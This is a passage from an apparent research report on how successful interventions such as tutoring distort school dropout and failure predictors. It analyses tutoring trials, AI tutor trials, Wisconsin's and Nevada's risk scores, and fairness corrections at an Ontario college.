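If call workers in Allegheny heard something alarming on the phone that never reached the records, the investigated children would have been at higher risk than children with similar records whom the county did not investigate. Both models would then underestimate the investigated children's risk. This would strengthen the case against the standard model, because these children's true need would be even further above its scores. But the no-investigation model would also be less accurate than it appears, and so would the estimated intervention strength of one third.

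Such errors can be large. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) simulated historical decisions that depended partly on a factor missing from the records. In a school, for example, that factor could be a teacher's knowledge that a student's parents are separating. As the missing factor's influence on treatment grew from zero to the highest level tested, the calibration error of a standard weighting method rose from 0.06 to 0.25.

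The Swiss study also assumes that a programme would work equally well with five times as many places. This assumption could be wrong if a course helps its graduates partly by moving them ahead of other jobseekers. Extra tutoring could also become less effective as it expands if a school runs out of good tutors.

Another option is to calculate a range instead of a single estimate. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, gave workers an algorithm's predictions of risk and estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had screened cases alone. For children whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would have screened out, the researchers made the assumption most favorable to the algorithm, that not investigating would have done no harm. They also tried different sizes for the effect of an investigation. Even under the favorable assumption, outcomes were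 slightly better when workers decided with the algorithm's predictions than under the algorithm alone, although the difference was not statistically significant for realistic effects.

### Student records

No education study appears to have repeated the Allegheny comparison of two models. The Canadian college system that McConvey and colleagues examined would be a natural candidate. It was trained on past completion, and because international students had completed at high rates, it consistently gave them the highest predicted chances of success. Domestic students and those of traditional college age were flagged at the highest rates. Some international students may have completed because of help they received, but checking this would require records of who received help.

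Much of the recent work on student records addresses different questions. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) used a doubly robust method to evaluate AI-guided student support, and warned that most colleges' own evaluations may suffer from selection bias, because students who get support differ from those who don't. Such a study can show whether support worked, but not whether a predictor trained afterwards would miss the students whom the support helped.

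*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) avoids the problem of rescued students by using records from courses with no interventions. It simulates rules for offering support to students whose weekly online activity suggests they may drop out, and tracks whether each rule widens gaps by gender or disability. But these records don't show how well support works, so the researchers had to assume how strong its effect would be.

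Randomised experiments avoid the untestable assumption. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) pooled 30 experiments that each assigned students to one of two conditions, and tested whether choosing the better condition separately for students with low and high prior achievement would narrow an 18-point gap in completion. The estimated change in the gap was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to +0.8). The conditions did make a difference in individual experiments, with an estimated effect larger than 5 points in one direction or the other in 43% of them. But both conditions already existed and neither was extra help such as a tutor, so the data can't show whether more help for low achievers would narrow the gap.

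## Randomised trials of how well tutoring works

In the tutoring model, the minority gets less help than before once intervention strength exceeds 0.476. Randomised trials, which assign tutoring by lottery, are the best way to tell whether real tutoring is that strong.

### From failure rates to strength

Call the failure rate p0 among students without tutors and p1 among students with them. Because of the lottery, p0 estimates the share of all students in the trial who would fail without a tutor, and p1 the share who would fail with one. The drop from p0 to p1 is the share of students whom tutoring rescues minus the share whom it causes to fail. If tutoring never harms anyone, the second share is zero and

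s = (p0 − p1) / p0 = 1 − p1 / p0.

If tutoring can harm, the same drop might come from more rescues, partly offset by new failures. There are limits to this. Tutoring can rescue only students who would otherwise fail, so the rescued share is at most p0. Every rescued student passes with a tutor, so it is also at most 1 − p1. Strength therefore lies between

max(0, 1 − p1 / p0) and min(1, (1 − p1) / p0).

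Suppose that 40 students in 100 fail without a tutor and 20 in 100 fail with one. If tutoring never harms, strength is 0.5. At the other extreme, tutoring rescues all 40 but causes 20 of the other 60 to fail, and strength is 1. A trial would find the same failure rates in both cases. The upper limit on strength is below 1 only if the failure rates without and with a tutor (p0 and p1) add up to more than 1, which would be unusually high for a school. Otherwise, a trial's failure rates can't rule out a strength of 1, and any more precise figure depends on the assumption that tutoring rarely harms.

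Trials also differ in what they assign by lottery. Usually it is an offer of tutoring, which some students never take up. Comparing everyone who had an offer with everyone who didn't gives the effect of the offer. To get the effect of taking part, researchers divide that effect by the difference in participation rates between the two groups, assuming that an offer does nothing for students who ignore it. If offers cut the failure rate by 4 percentage points and led 40 more students in every 100 to take part, the failure rate among those 40 fell by 10 points. The strength of tutoring for those students also depends on how often they would have failed without the offer. To estimate this, researchers use the failure rate of students who ignored an offer to work out how many of the control group's failures came from similar students. The remaining failures came from students who would have taken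 part if offered tutoring.

### From test scores to strength

Many trials measure test scores instead of failures and report gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Converting such a gain into a strength requires assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that tutoring raises every student's score by the same amount.

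If 40% of students fail without a tutor, the pass mark is 0.253 standard deviations below their average. After a gain of 0.26, it is 0.513 below the average of the tutored students, and 30.4% of them still fail. Strength is 1 − 0.304 / 0.4, or 0.24. In general, for a gain of d,

s = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p0) − d) / p0,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Gain in standard deviations | Strength if 40% would fail | Strength if 20% would fail |
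|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Reaching the model's threshold of 0.476 takes a gain of about 0.55 when 40% would fail, and about 0.41 when 20% would.

### Intensive maths tutoring in Chicago

*Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reports two large trials that measured course failure directly. The first began in 2013 with 2,633 students in 12 Chicago high schools, nearly all of them boys from low-income families. The second began a year later with 2,710 students and included girls. Students who accepted the offer of tutoring shared a tutor with one other student for 50 minutes every school day, on top of their regular maths class. Most tutors were recent graduates with about 100 hours of training.

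Only about 40% of the students offered tutoring attended any sessions. Most of the rest had enrolled at a different school or couldn't fit the sessions into their timetables, and few had refused. The table pools both trials.

| | Share of maths courses failed without the programme | Reduction | Strength if tutoring never harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students with an offer | 17.3% | 3.6 points | 0.21 |
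| Students who took part | 18.4% | 8.6 points | 0.47 |

The strength for participants is almost exactly the model's threshold, but it is uncertain. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 4 to 13 points, which corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.70. These figures treat the share of courses failed as the share of students failing. They also compare the programme with ordinary support, which included some much lighter tutoring for about a quarter of the first trial's control group.

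The estimate of strength would be considerably higher if tutoring harmed even a few students. The sessions replaced either a second period of algebra or an elective such as art, and a few students might have done better with their original timetable. If tutoring caused 2% of the participants who would otherwise have passed to fail, it must have helped more of the others pass to produce the same results, and strength would be 0.56.

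Strength also depends on which outcome a school predicts. Among participants, tutoring reduced failures in other core subjects by 4.8 percentage points from 19.8%, a strength of 0.24. It reduced the share who did not graduate on time by 1.3 points from 21.7%, a strength of 0.06, but this estimate is imprecise and the true strength could be anywhere from zero to 0.35. The same tutoring could therefore badly distort a predictor of algebra failure while barely affecting a predictor of graduation.

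The Chicago data can also be used to check the test-score conversion. Participants' maths scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the first trial and 0.40 in the second. Using the failure rates that participants would have had without the programme, these gains convert to strengths of 0.24 and 0.47. The strengths calculated directly from course failures are 0.48 and 0.43. The conversion gave half the direct figure in the first trial and was close in the second, so converted figures are only a rough guide.

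One reason may be that the tests were too hard to measure progress among the weakest students. Guryan and colleagues found that tutoring raised maths grades for students in all four quarters of prior attainment, but they found no significant gain in test scores in the bottom quarter. A student who starts ninth grade with third-grade skills can learn a lot without answering any more ninth-grade questions correctly.

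### Trials of early warning programmes

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system or to carry on as usual for a year. The schools had 37,671 students in their first or second year.

| | Usual practice | Early warning system | Reduction as a share of the usual rate |
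|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one course | 26% | 21% | 0.19 |
| Chronically absent | 14% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Low grade average | 19% | 17% | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Suspended | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | 0 |

The last column applies the strength formula to every student in the school, including those whom nobody flagged or helped. Unlike strength, it therefore depends on how many more students got help as well as how well the help worked. If the system brought extra help to a third of the students who would have failed a course, that help would need a strength of about 0.58 to reduce failures by 19%.

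The trial didn't establish how the system achieved even this much. Nearly all the schools that adopted it carried out little of the planned process. They reviewed student data no more often than the other schools and offered no more interventions. Their staff may have targeted the same help better or given more attention to attendance.

*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) reports a second trial, in 41 high schools in a single state. Some of the schools had a half-time staff member to monitor ninth graders' warning signs and arrange help. Chronic absence was lower in those schools, as in the first trial. Unlike the first trial, this one found no significant difference in course failure, nor did it find one in credits earned or average attendance.

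College advising offers one more figure. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points. If half the students would otherwise not have graduated, that would be a strength of 0.14. (They also mention an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system that suggested weak or null effects.)

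### What happens when tutoring expands

The Chicago programme cost around $3,500 per student per year at the time, and most districts could not afford it for every student who needed it. Cheaper and larger programmes tend to work less well. Kraft, Schueler and Falken reviewed 265 randomised trials and found a large average gain from tutoring (Education Week, 2025). The gain shrank by a half to two thirds when they counted only large American programmes and standardised tests, and larger programmes had smaller gains. Kraft attributes this partly to more students per tutor and less time in sessions.

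If small programmes produce average gains of about 0.3 standard deviations, as other reviews have found, a reduction of that size leaves a gain of 0.10 to 0.15. With 40% of students failing, this converts to an intervention strength of roughly 0.10 to 0.14.

Recent results are at or below this level. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers found tiny or no academic benefits from large tutoring efforts in Nashville and Washington, D.C., and evidence from the 2023–24 school year was similar. *Beyond the Classroom* (2025), a trial of a smaller programme that gave intensive literacy tutoring to 333 pupils in a suburban district, also found no significant average effect.

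### AI tutors

AI tutors could in principle avoid the trade-off between quality and cost. Their results in trials so far range from substantial gains to almost none.

The largest gain from a trial with a clear design comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, half of which used an AI tutor in some of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned and led the sessions, and students worked in pairs. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations across the classrooms with the tutor, which converts to a strength of 0.24 if 40% of students would otherwise fail. For students who completed the intended 12 hours, the estimated gain was 0.38 and the strength 0.34. The 95% interval for the 0.26 gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, and even its upper end gives a strength of only 0.43.

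Students who were already good at maths gained the most. Each standard deviation of prior attainment added 0.195 to the gain, so the estimated benefit disappears for students about 1.3 standard deviations below average. This breaks the assumption that everyone gains equally, and the students below the pass mark are mostly the weaker ones, who gain less. If students would have kept their original ranking without the tutor, the intervention's strength falls from 0.24 to about 0.16.

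Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) randomly assigned grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and its AI tutor in daily remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and by an estimated 0.14 for students who took part for the full year. If 40% of students fail, these gains convert to strengths of 0.06 to 0.08 and 0.13. Since the trial enrolled students who were already behind, more than 40% might fail, which would lower the strength.

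The AI may have contributed little even to these gains, which are similar to the gains from the platform without it. Students could open the tutor with one click, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Other trials have also had low use. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary pupils given an AI literacy platform without a human helper never used it, although the school had set aside time for it.

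The Tennessee schools also chose students for remedial sessions partly by their latest test scores, so a student whose score improved enough lost the place. This resembles the problem in the tutoring model. Among first-year students who continued into the second autumn, 46% were above the cut-off. Some of them may have needed the sessions to stay above it, just as Dana needed her tutor to pass algebra.

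*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a larger gain, of 0.33 standard deviations, among English students revising for national science exams. This is equivalent to a strength of 0.30 if 40% of students would fail without tutoring. But 31% of the 929 students never took the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the tutored group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

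A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), involved 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own science and mathematics classes, and learning improved.

### When strength is zero or the help does harm

At a strength of zero, the observational and counterfactual tests agree, so a school could assign tutors perfectly fairly, but the tutoring would have no effect.

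Strength is a share of students, so it can't be negative. If failures rise, the help is causing some students to fail. Suppose a badly designed tutor lowered every student's score, raising the failure rate from 40% to 55%. Strength would be zero, and a quarter of the students who would have passed without the tutor would fail because of it.

The school's records would then exaggerate how many students need help. Suppose the minority students in the model had used such a tutor, and 30% of those who didn't need help had access to it. The predictor would flag about 15% of the students who would pass on their own, compared with 10% if the tutor were harmless. Giving flagged students the same tutor would harm some of them again, and their failures would make the flags look right.

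### Whether some groups gain more than others

The tutoring model assumes that tutoring has the same strength for both groups, but trials have rarely had enough students to test this. In Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Not Too Late*, the offer of tutoring reduced the share of maths courses failed by 3.0 percentage points for Black students and 3.3 points for Hispanic students. The 0.3-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, which is larger than either effect. Take-up was 35% among Black students and 43% among Hispanic students, so equal offers would still have led to different opportunity rates.

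Other comparisons are similarly uncertain. Participants in the second trial had 43% fewer failures than they would have had without tutoring. The reduction was 35% among girls, but the result for girls alone was not statistically significant. In both trials combined, failures fell by 38% among ninth graders and 53% among tenth graders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost 90% of the Chicago students qualified for subsidised lunches, so the trials provide little evidence on whether the effect varies with family income. Oreopoulos and Low detected no differences in effect by student characteristics or prior attainment, but could rule out only large ones.

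The strongest evidence that tutoring's effect varies between students is for prior attainment and comes from the Sierra Leone trial, although grades in the Chicago trial suggest gains at every level of attainment. If weaker students benefit less, the strength of tutoring will usually be lower in a group with more students in need.

This can happen even if everyone's score rises equally. In the tutoring model, 40% of the minority and 20% of the majority would fail without help. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations in both groups would give a strength of 0.24 for the minority and 0.32 for the majority, because more of the minority's failing students are far below the pass mark. With the model's baseline opportunity rates, tutors would rescue 14% of the minority's needy students and 13% of the majority's. The share of needy students the predictor misses would then be 1 percentage point higher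 in the minority than in the majority. The gap would be 3.4 points if strength were 0.24 in both groups, so it is smaller here partly because tutoring did less for the minority than for the majority.

### Where real programmes fall in the model

Most of the programmes with usable figures have strengths between about 0.05 and 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.476. In this range, the predictor would help a minority with a baseline opportunity rate of 0.6. At a strength of 0.2, for example, the minority's rate would rise to 0.72 and the majority's to 0.74. Only the Chicago programme comes close to the threshold, with a strength of 0.47 among the students who took part. At that strength, the minority's rate would stay at 0.60.

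Even a programme as strong as Chicago's would not usually cause a loss, because a group loses at that strength only if more than 60% of its needy students were already attending. If a district offered the programme to 60% of its needy students and 42% of those took part, only about a quarter of needy students would have a tutor. The trials suggest that few districts would reach more than 60% of needy students with tutoring this effective, since programmes tend to weaken as they grow.

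A small, well-funded school might be an exception, because it might tutor nearly all its struggling students intensively. If 70% of a group's needy students already had tutors, the threshold would be 0.20, which several of the programmes exceed. All of these strengths are calculated by assuming that tutoring never harms, so the true values may be higher.

Students whom tutoring was already rescuing can also lose their tutors when the strength is low, because the model's predictor still flags only 38% of the minority students whom a tutor would rescue. In the district of 10,000 students with a strength of 0.2, 240 of the minority's 1,200 needy students would pass with a tutor, and 144 of them had one before the predictor was used. If tutors went only to flagged students, only 91 of the 240 would have one, so 53 more minority students would fail even though the group's opportunity rate would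 rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

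## Early warning systems in use in schools

Tutoring trials show how much help can change results, but not what happens when a predictor is used to decide who gets it. Three cases have enough public evidence to examine: a dropout warning system in Wisconsin, a graduation score that Nevada uses to distribute school funding, and a study of fairness corrections based on an Ontario college's records. For each case, this section describes what outcome the predictor was trained on, whether the training data included students whom schools had helped, how its fairness was checked, and what happened to the help.

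### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicts which students are at risk of dropping out so that schools can step in. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly ten years of its data and found that the scores accurately sort students by dropout risk. DEWS may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

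A predictor can sort students accurately and still miss many who need help, because rescued students count as graduates.

Help that raises the graduation rate only slightly can still distort the records a lot, because the extra graduates can be a large share of the students who would otherwise have dropped out. If a share g of students would graduate without the system and the system raises that rate by a proportion r, it keeps a share r × g / (1 − g) of the others from dropping out, assuming it never causes anyone to drop out.

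| Rise in the graduation rate | Share of non-graduates rescued, if 90% would graduate anyway | Share rescued, if 75% would graduate anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% |
| 3% | 27% | 9% |
| 5% | 45% | 15% |
| 9% | 81% | 27% |

In the tutoring model, minority students ended up with less help once tutoring had been getting more than 29% of those who would otherwise not have graduated to do so. If 90% of students would graduate without tutoring, that level corresponds to a rise in the graduation rate of just over 3%. The Wisconsin estimate is consistent with anything from almost no distortion to a great deal.

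If DEWS added nothing to what schools were already doing, a model trained on recent records should be no more distorted by past help than one trained on older records. Both could still be distorted, because counsellors and tutors were helping students before the state had a predictor, and the students they kept from dropping out are recorded as graduates.

Error rates for different racial groups are hard to interpret because a student who was correctly flagged and then helped can look like a false alarm. If schools respond more effectively to flags on white students than to flags on Black students, more of the flags on white students will look like false alarms, and the predictor will look biased against white students.

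### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues mainly argue that Wisconsin could target help just as efficiently without individual scores, by using a simple rule based only on a student's surroundings, such as the school and district. In their view, this would hold even if individual predictions were highly accurate and the help worked, because dropping out in Wisconsin depends so heavily on where students go to school. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, individual prediction does better than choosing whole schools or neighbourhoods only when inequality between them is low and the budget is high.

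Choosing schools rather than individual students would also change what happens to students whom the help keeps from dropping out. Suppose that without help, 40 of 100 students would drop out at one school and 20 of 100 at another, and that the state helps everyone at the first school. If the help prevents 12 dropouts, 28 students still drop out, so the first school still has the higher rate and the 12 keep their help. With a predictor that scores students individually, the state might have withdrawn their help one by one. But if the help prevented more than 20 dropouts, the first school would have the lower rate and everyone there would lose support, as happened with the two student profiles. While the state helps only the first school, the 20 students at the second who need help get none.

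### Nevada's graduation score

Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company that sells student-records software, calculates a "GRAD score" between 50 and 150 for each student, with low scores for students who seem unlikely to graduate on time. Schools in several states use the score to pick out individual students, but Nevada uses it to distribute money (Education Week, 2024). Districts there receive an extra 35% of the state's basic per-pupil funding for each student who counts as "at risk".

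The score uses about 75 pieces of information on grades, attendance, behaviour and stability at home. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Definition History* (2024), the model is based on ten years of data from all the company's customers. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state by the research organisation WestEd, states that the model compares students with similar students in earlier cohorts. Neither document describes removing or marking students whom schools had helped, so students who graduated because of that help presumably appear in the training data as ordinary graduates.

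Before the change, a student counted as at risk if eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. The department's figures for the two budget years are:

| | 2022, lunch eligibility | 2024, GRAD score |
|---|---|---|
| Students counted as at risk | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per student | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The number of at-risk students fell by 74%, while the total more than tripled. Most of the students who lost the status came from low-income families but had scores above the new cut-off. In 2023/24, 42% of Nevada students qualified automatically for school lunches because their families were in an assistance programme, a stricter measure of poverty than lunch eligibility in general. Based on Tanner and colleagues' percentages, only about 35% of these students were in the at-risk group.

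### Why the Nevada count fell

The number of students funded as at-risk fell because of the new definition and its cut-off. A 2023 law limits the at-risk group to the fifth of students most in need of help to graduate. The number is lower still because Nevada doesn't pay the at-risk supplement for students it already funds as English learners or through special education. A model trained on different outcomes would have put different students in the at-risk group, but the group would still have been a fifth of all students.

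The old definition also inflated the earlier count, because everyone at a school counted as eligible for free lunches if enough students there were poor. Tanner and colleagues' figures imply that automatic lunch eligibility would have given a count of about 150,000 in 2022/23. Part of the fall therefore came from dropping a very broad measure of poverty, and the rest came from the limit of one fifth.

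Accounts differ on how the state arrived at one fifth. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, told the state's Commission on School Funding that officials had started with the number of students they wanted to serve and worked backwards. The Nevada Department of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Commission Meeting* (2024) partly support this. An official said the 20% setting came with the product and raising it would have reduced the money per student. He and a colleague also pointed out that 20% roughly matched the share of Nevada students who don't graduate.

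The department's settings define high risk as the lowest 5% of scores and moderate risk as the next 15%, so those categories would contain 20% of students however well Nevada's schools were doing. This conflicts with commission member Punam Mathur's argument that nobody had chosen 20% as a cut-off, and that it was simply the share of students whom the algorithm put at medium or high risk.

Another member, Mark Mathers, objected to the comparison with the graduation rate. He said that if 20% of students are at risk and 20% fail to graduate, then the state has done nothing to help them. If existing help works, some students who need it graduate, so a cut-off that matches observed failures is too low to cover everyone in need.

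The fall is not an example of the result in the 2021 tutoring model. Of the students the score now labels at-risk, 96% also qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, so the old definition would have covered nearly all of them. Before the change, the share of students needing help who had at-risk status was probably very high. Almost any rule that selects only a fifth of students would lower that share, even if the extra money had never helped anyone. At-risk status also differs from a tutor because it was worth about 13 times as much after the change as before.

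### Students who lose the status as their scores rise

In Nevada, 16,984 students lost at-risk status between 2022/23 and 2023/24 because their scores changed, and 19,055 gained it. Those who lost it were 27% of the original group, or about a third of those who stayed in the state's public schools and did not move into another funding category. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* argues that students can lose the resources that helped them succeed.

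Even a model trained on perfect data could overlook a student who still needs a tutor. When tutoring improves a student's grades and attendance, those improvements enter the student's file and raise the score. An Infinite Campus representative told the commission that the model considers only the current and previous years, so two good years with a tutor would remove every sign of earlier trouble from the data used to score the student.

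It isn't clear how often this happens. Scores vary from year to year for many reasons, and because the cut-off is a percentile, when one person rises above it, another falls below. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of about 0.82 between the two years, a third of the lowest fifth would move above the cut-off even without help. A fairly stable score with some noise would therefore produce this much turnover, so we can't tell from it how many of the 16,984 improved because of extra support.

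Students who lose the status may still get help. The money goes to districts and schools, and commission member Jason Goudie said he knew of no principals who helped only students in the lowest fifth. After-school tutoring, for example, was open to everyone. But the effect on a school can still be large. Another member, Dusty Casey, said that his school had funding for only three of its almost 800 students, and that all three had since left.

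### Checking the Nevada score for fairness

In 2023/24, 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of white students and 4% of Asian students were in the at-risk group. These gaps may reflect differences in need, so they don't by themselves show that the score is unfair. Tanner and colleagues also found that students with low test scores and students in special education were more likely to be in the group, which makes the score look plausible. But when they compared the score with other measures, they assumed that it accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating.

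Commission members were mainly concerned that the model uses race and gender. The company replied that these had a very small predictive effect and that it would re-examine them at the next annual retraining. Removing them wouldn't correct the scores of students who resemble earlier students who graduated because they were helped. MuckRock's *Nevada Infinite Campus funding and model records* is a request to the state for the model's error rates and its performance by race, gender and language. An observational fairness test would require these figures, and a counterfactual test would also require an estimate of who would have graduated without help.

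### What Nevada has done since

In March 2024 the commission voted to remove the one-fifth limit and let the State Board of Education decide every two years how many students should qualify. The limit was still in the law in May 2026, when the Nevada Department of Education's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed its removal as one of four possible topics for the single bill that the commission may propose. In August 2025, members of a State Board subcommittee expressed concern about relying on the score but took no formal action, according to the Nevada Department of Education (2025).

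The state has also begun to study whether the funding helps students. The Nevada Department of Education (2026) planned to estimate how at-risk status affects test scores, absence and graduation. In April 2026, the group reviewing the at-risk definition was still waiting for data on its effects, according to the department's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The department listed impact findings among its meeting materials for July.

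Tanner and colleagues had already studied a related kind of support, the package of help that Nevada gives its lowest-rated schools, which 39% of at-risk students attend. The package generally improved results in maths and English, especially in Clark County, the district that includes Las Vegas. The gains were somewhat smaller for at-risk students than for their schoolmates. If extra help works less well for the students with the lowest scores, it will cause later models to underestimate their need by less.

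### Fairness corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues examined what a college can do about fairness when a vendor controls its predictor. They couldn't experiment on the working system, so they built a replica with the same type of model. They trained it on half of the college's 168,550 records and tested it on a quarter. The replica used information available at enrolment to predict whether a student would finish a programme in the allowed time. Leaving for lack of money, transferring elsewhere and failing all counted as the same bad outcome.

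McConvey and colleagues then applied six published fairness corrections, treating the replica as a black box. Most of the corrections adjusted the replica's scores using only students' groups and past outcomes. As implemented, two of the six treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When students were grouped by residency, this was international students, even though the model already gave them the highest predicted chance of success.

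The *reject option* correction changes predictions near the cut-off, so that borderline students in the supposedly disadvantaged group count as likely to succeed and borderline students in other groups do not. *Bias mitigation* uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces predictions that seem biased. The table restates some of the published results as shares of students flagged for help. The last row shows a third correction, meant to flag half of every group.

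| | All domestic students | All international students | Domestic students who did not finish | International students who did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24% | 8% | 56% | 44% |
| Reject option | 29% | 8% | 62% | 42% |
| Bias mitigation | 24% | 4% | 56% | 23% |
| Equal flag rates | 53% | 56% | 84% | 91% |

Bias mitigation did the most damage. The published rates imply that about 2,760 of the 17,738 international students in the test data did not finish. The uncorrected replica flagged roughly 1,200 of them, and the corrected version only about 630. When a flag brings help, a struggling student who is predicted to succeed misses out on it, so the correction took support away from the group it had labelled disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues instead describe the correction as favouring a group that was already advantaged, because more of its members were predicted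 to succeed.

The fault came from these implementations' choice to define disadvantage by group size. When McConvey and colleagues instead identified the disadvantaged group from the predictions, reject option narrowed the residency gap. But reject option could do harm even when the group was correctly identified. Students with another or unknown gender were the smallest gender category and did have the lowest predicted success. Of the 24 in the test data who did not finish, the replica missed 7 before reject option was applied and 10 afterwards.

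Some corrections made groups more equal by serving everyone worse. One cut the share of struggling men whom the replica flagged from 59% to 27%, and the share of struggling women from 44% to 16%, which narrowed the gap from about 16 percentage points to 10. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre". The correction with equal flag rates found far more struggling students, but it flagged over half of all students, and McConvey and colleagues judged that advisers could handle 8% to 25%. The two remaining methods changed little.

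All of these tests used observed outcomes. The college had run warning and support programmes for years but could not supply records of who took part, so an unknown number of its successful students finished only because they received help. Counting them among the students who needed help could change the comparison between groups. Suppose advisers had rescued 26% of the domestic students who would otherwise not have finished, but no international students, and that the replica flags rescued students as rarely as others who succeed. The replica would then flag about 44% of the students who needed help in each group, and the apparent disadvantage of struggling international students would disappear. A difference in past help that large may be unlikely, but nobody can rule it out without records.

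McConvey and colleagues warn that the replica's individual predictions may differ from those of the college's real system, so the rates are only a rough guide to scale. The way the corrections failed probably applies more widely, because any college that can only adjust a vendor's scores has to decide which group needs the adjustment.

### The advice to use equalized odds

Schools that look for guidance on fairness may be told to use the observational test, equalized odds. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) recommended it over demographic parity for systems that identify students who need support. Their argument depends on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", meaning that differences in recorded outcomes reflect real differences between groups. They accept that grading can be biased, but reason that grades,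 once set, determine who graduates.

They also argue that the test should reduce inequality over time. Minority groups tend to have more students who fail, so a predictor that satisfies equalized odds will flag a larger share of their students. If the help works, the gap in results should narrow.

The tutoring model supports the first step. At an intervention strength of 0.5, the predictor flags 29.6% of minority students and 21.2% of majority students. Whether the gap narrows depends on what the school was doing before:

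| | Minority students who fail | Majority students who fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutoring | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Tutors chosen by staff | 28% | 16% | 12 points |
| Tutors then moved to flagged students | 32.4% | 14.8% | 17.6 points |

In a school that had no tutoring, the advice works as Dunkelau and Duong expect, and a predictor with the same error rates would reduce the gap from 20 points to 12. In the model's district, where staff had already found tutors for 60% of the minority's needy students, following the flags widens the gap from 12 points to 17.6. Tutoring would work for half of all needy students, but many of those flagged had tutors before and failed anyway, so it keeps only 32% of the minority's flagged needy students and 39% of the majority's from failing. The argument is based on comparing the two groups' flags and doesn't account for the help that each group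 would lose.

Successful help also undermines the assumption behind the advice, since recorded outcomes reflect need well only before a school has any effective support.

In explaining what a good prediction would be, Dunkelau and Duong come close to the counterfactual test. They describe students with a good outcome as those who will graduate "without further intervention", but their formulas use the measured outcome rather than the outcome without help (Y0). If Y0 replaces the measured outcome, their reasons for wanting equal error rates still hold, and the objection based on the model no longer applies.

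### Help before and after a predictor

No published study appears to have measured whether students who would fail without help were more or less likely to get it after a school adopted a predictor. The Wisconsin evaluation estimated the effect on graduation. Nevada counted students and dollars, and its planned impact analysis concerns how well the support works, which is closer to intervention strength than to the opportunity rate. The Ontario study tracked flags but had no record of the help that resulted from them.

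To measure the change, researchers would need to know which students had help before and after the predictor was introduced, and which group each student belongs to. They would also need to estimate who would have failed without help, either by making assumptions about past decisions or by withholding help from some students. In Nevada, they would also have to trace the money from the school's budget to the students who attended the tutoring it paid for.

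Recording which students have a tutor is the easier part, but a school has to start early. A district without this record from the year before it switches to a predictor may never be able to work out its baseline opportunity rate.

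## Predicting the outcome without help: methods, costs and objections

A school that records who had a tutor can use the outcome without help (Y0), instead of the observed outcome, to train its predictor and check the predictor's fairness. The simplest way is to train the predictor only on students who had no tutor, as the no-investigation model in Allegheny County was trained only on screened-out calls.

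In the school with two profiles, training only on untutored students removes the error that strong tutoring caused. Before the school had a predictor, teachers left 100 of the 1,000 H students and 900 of the 1,000 L students without tutors. Of these, 80 H students (80%) and 360 L students (40%) failed. A predictor trained on these untutored students flags H however well tutoring works, because its training data include no students who passed because of tutoring.

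### What the school has to assume

To estimate Y0 for students who did have tutors, Mishler and colleagues rely on the same three assumptions as the Allegheny comparison. In school terms, they are:

- Tutoring one student doesn't affect another student's result.
- Every kind of student sometimes goes without a tutor.
- The records contain everything that influenced both who got a tutor and who would fail without one.

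Tutoring can easily affect other students. If tutored students need less of the teacher's time, some classmates who would otherwise have failed may pass. The results of untutored students then understate how many would fail in a school with no tutors.

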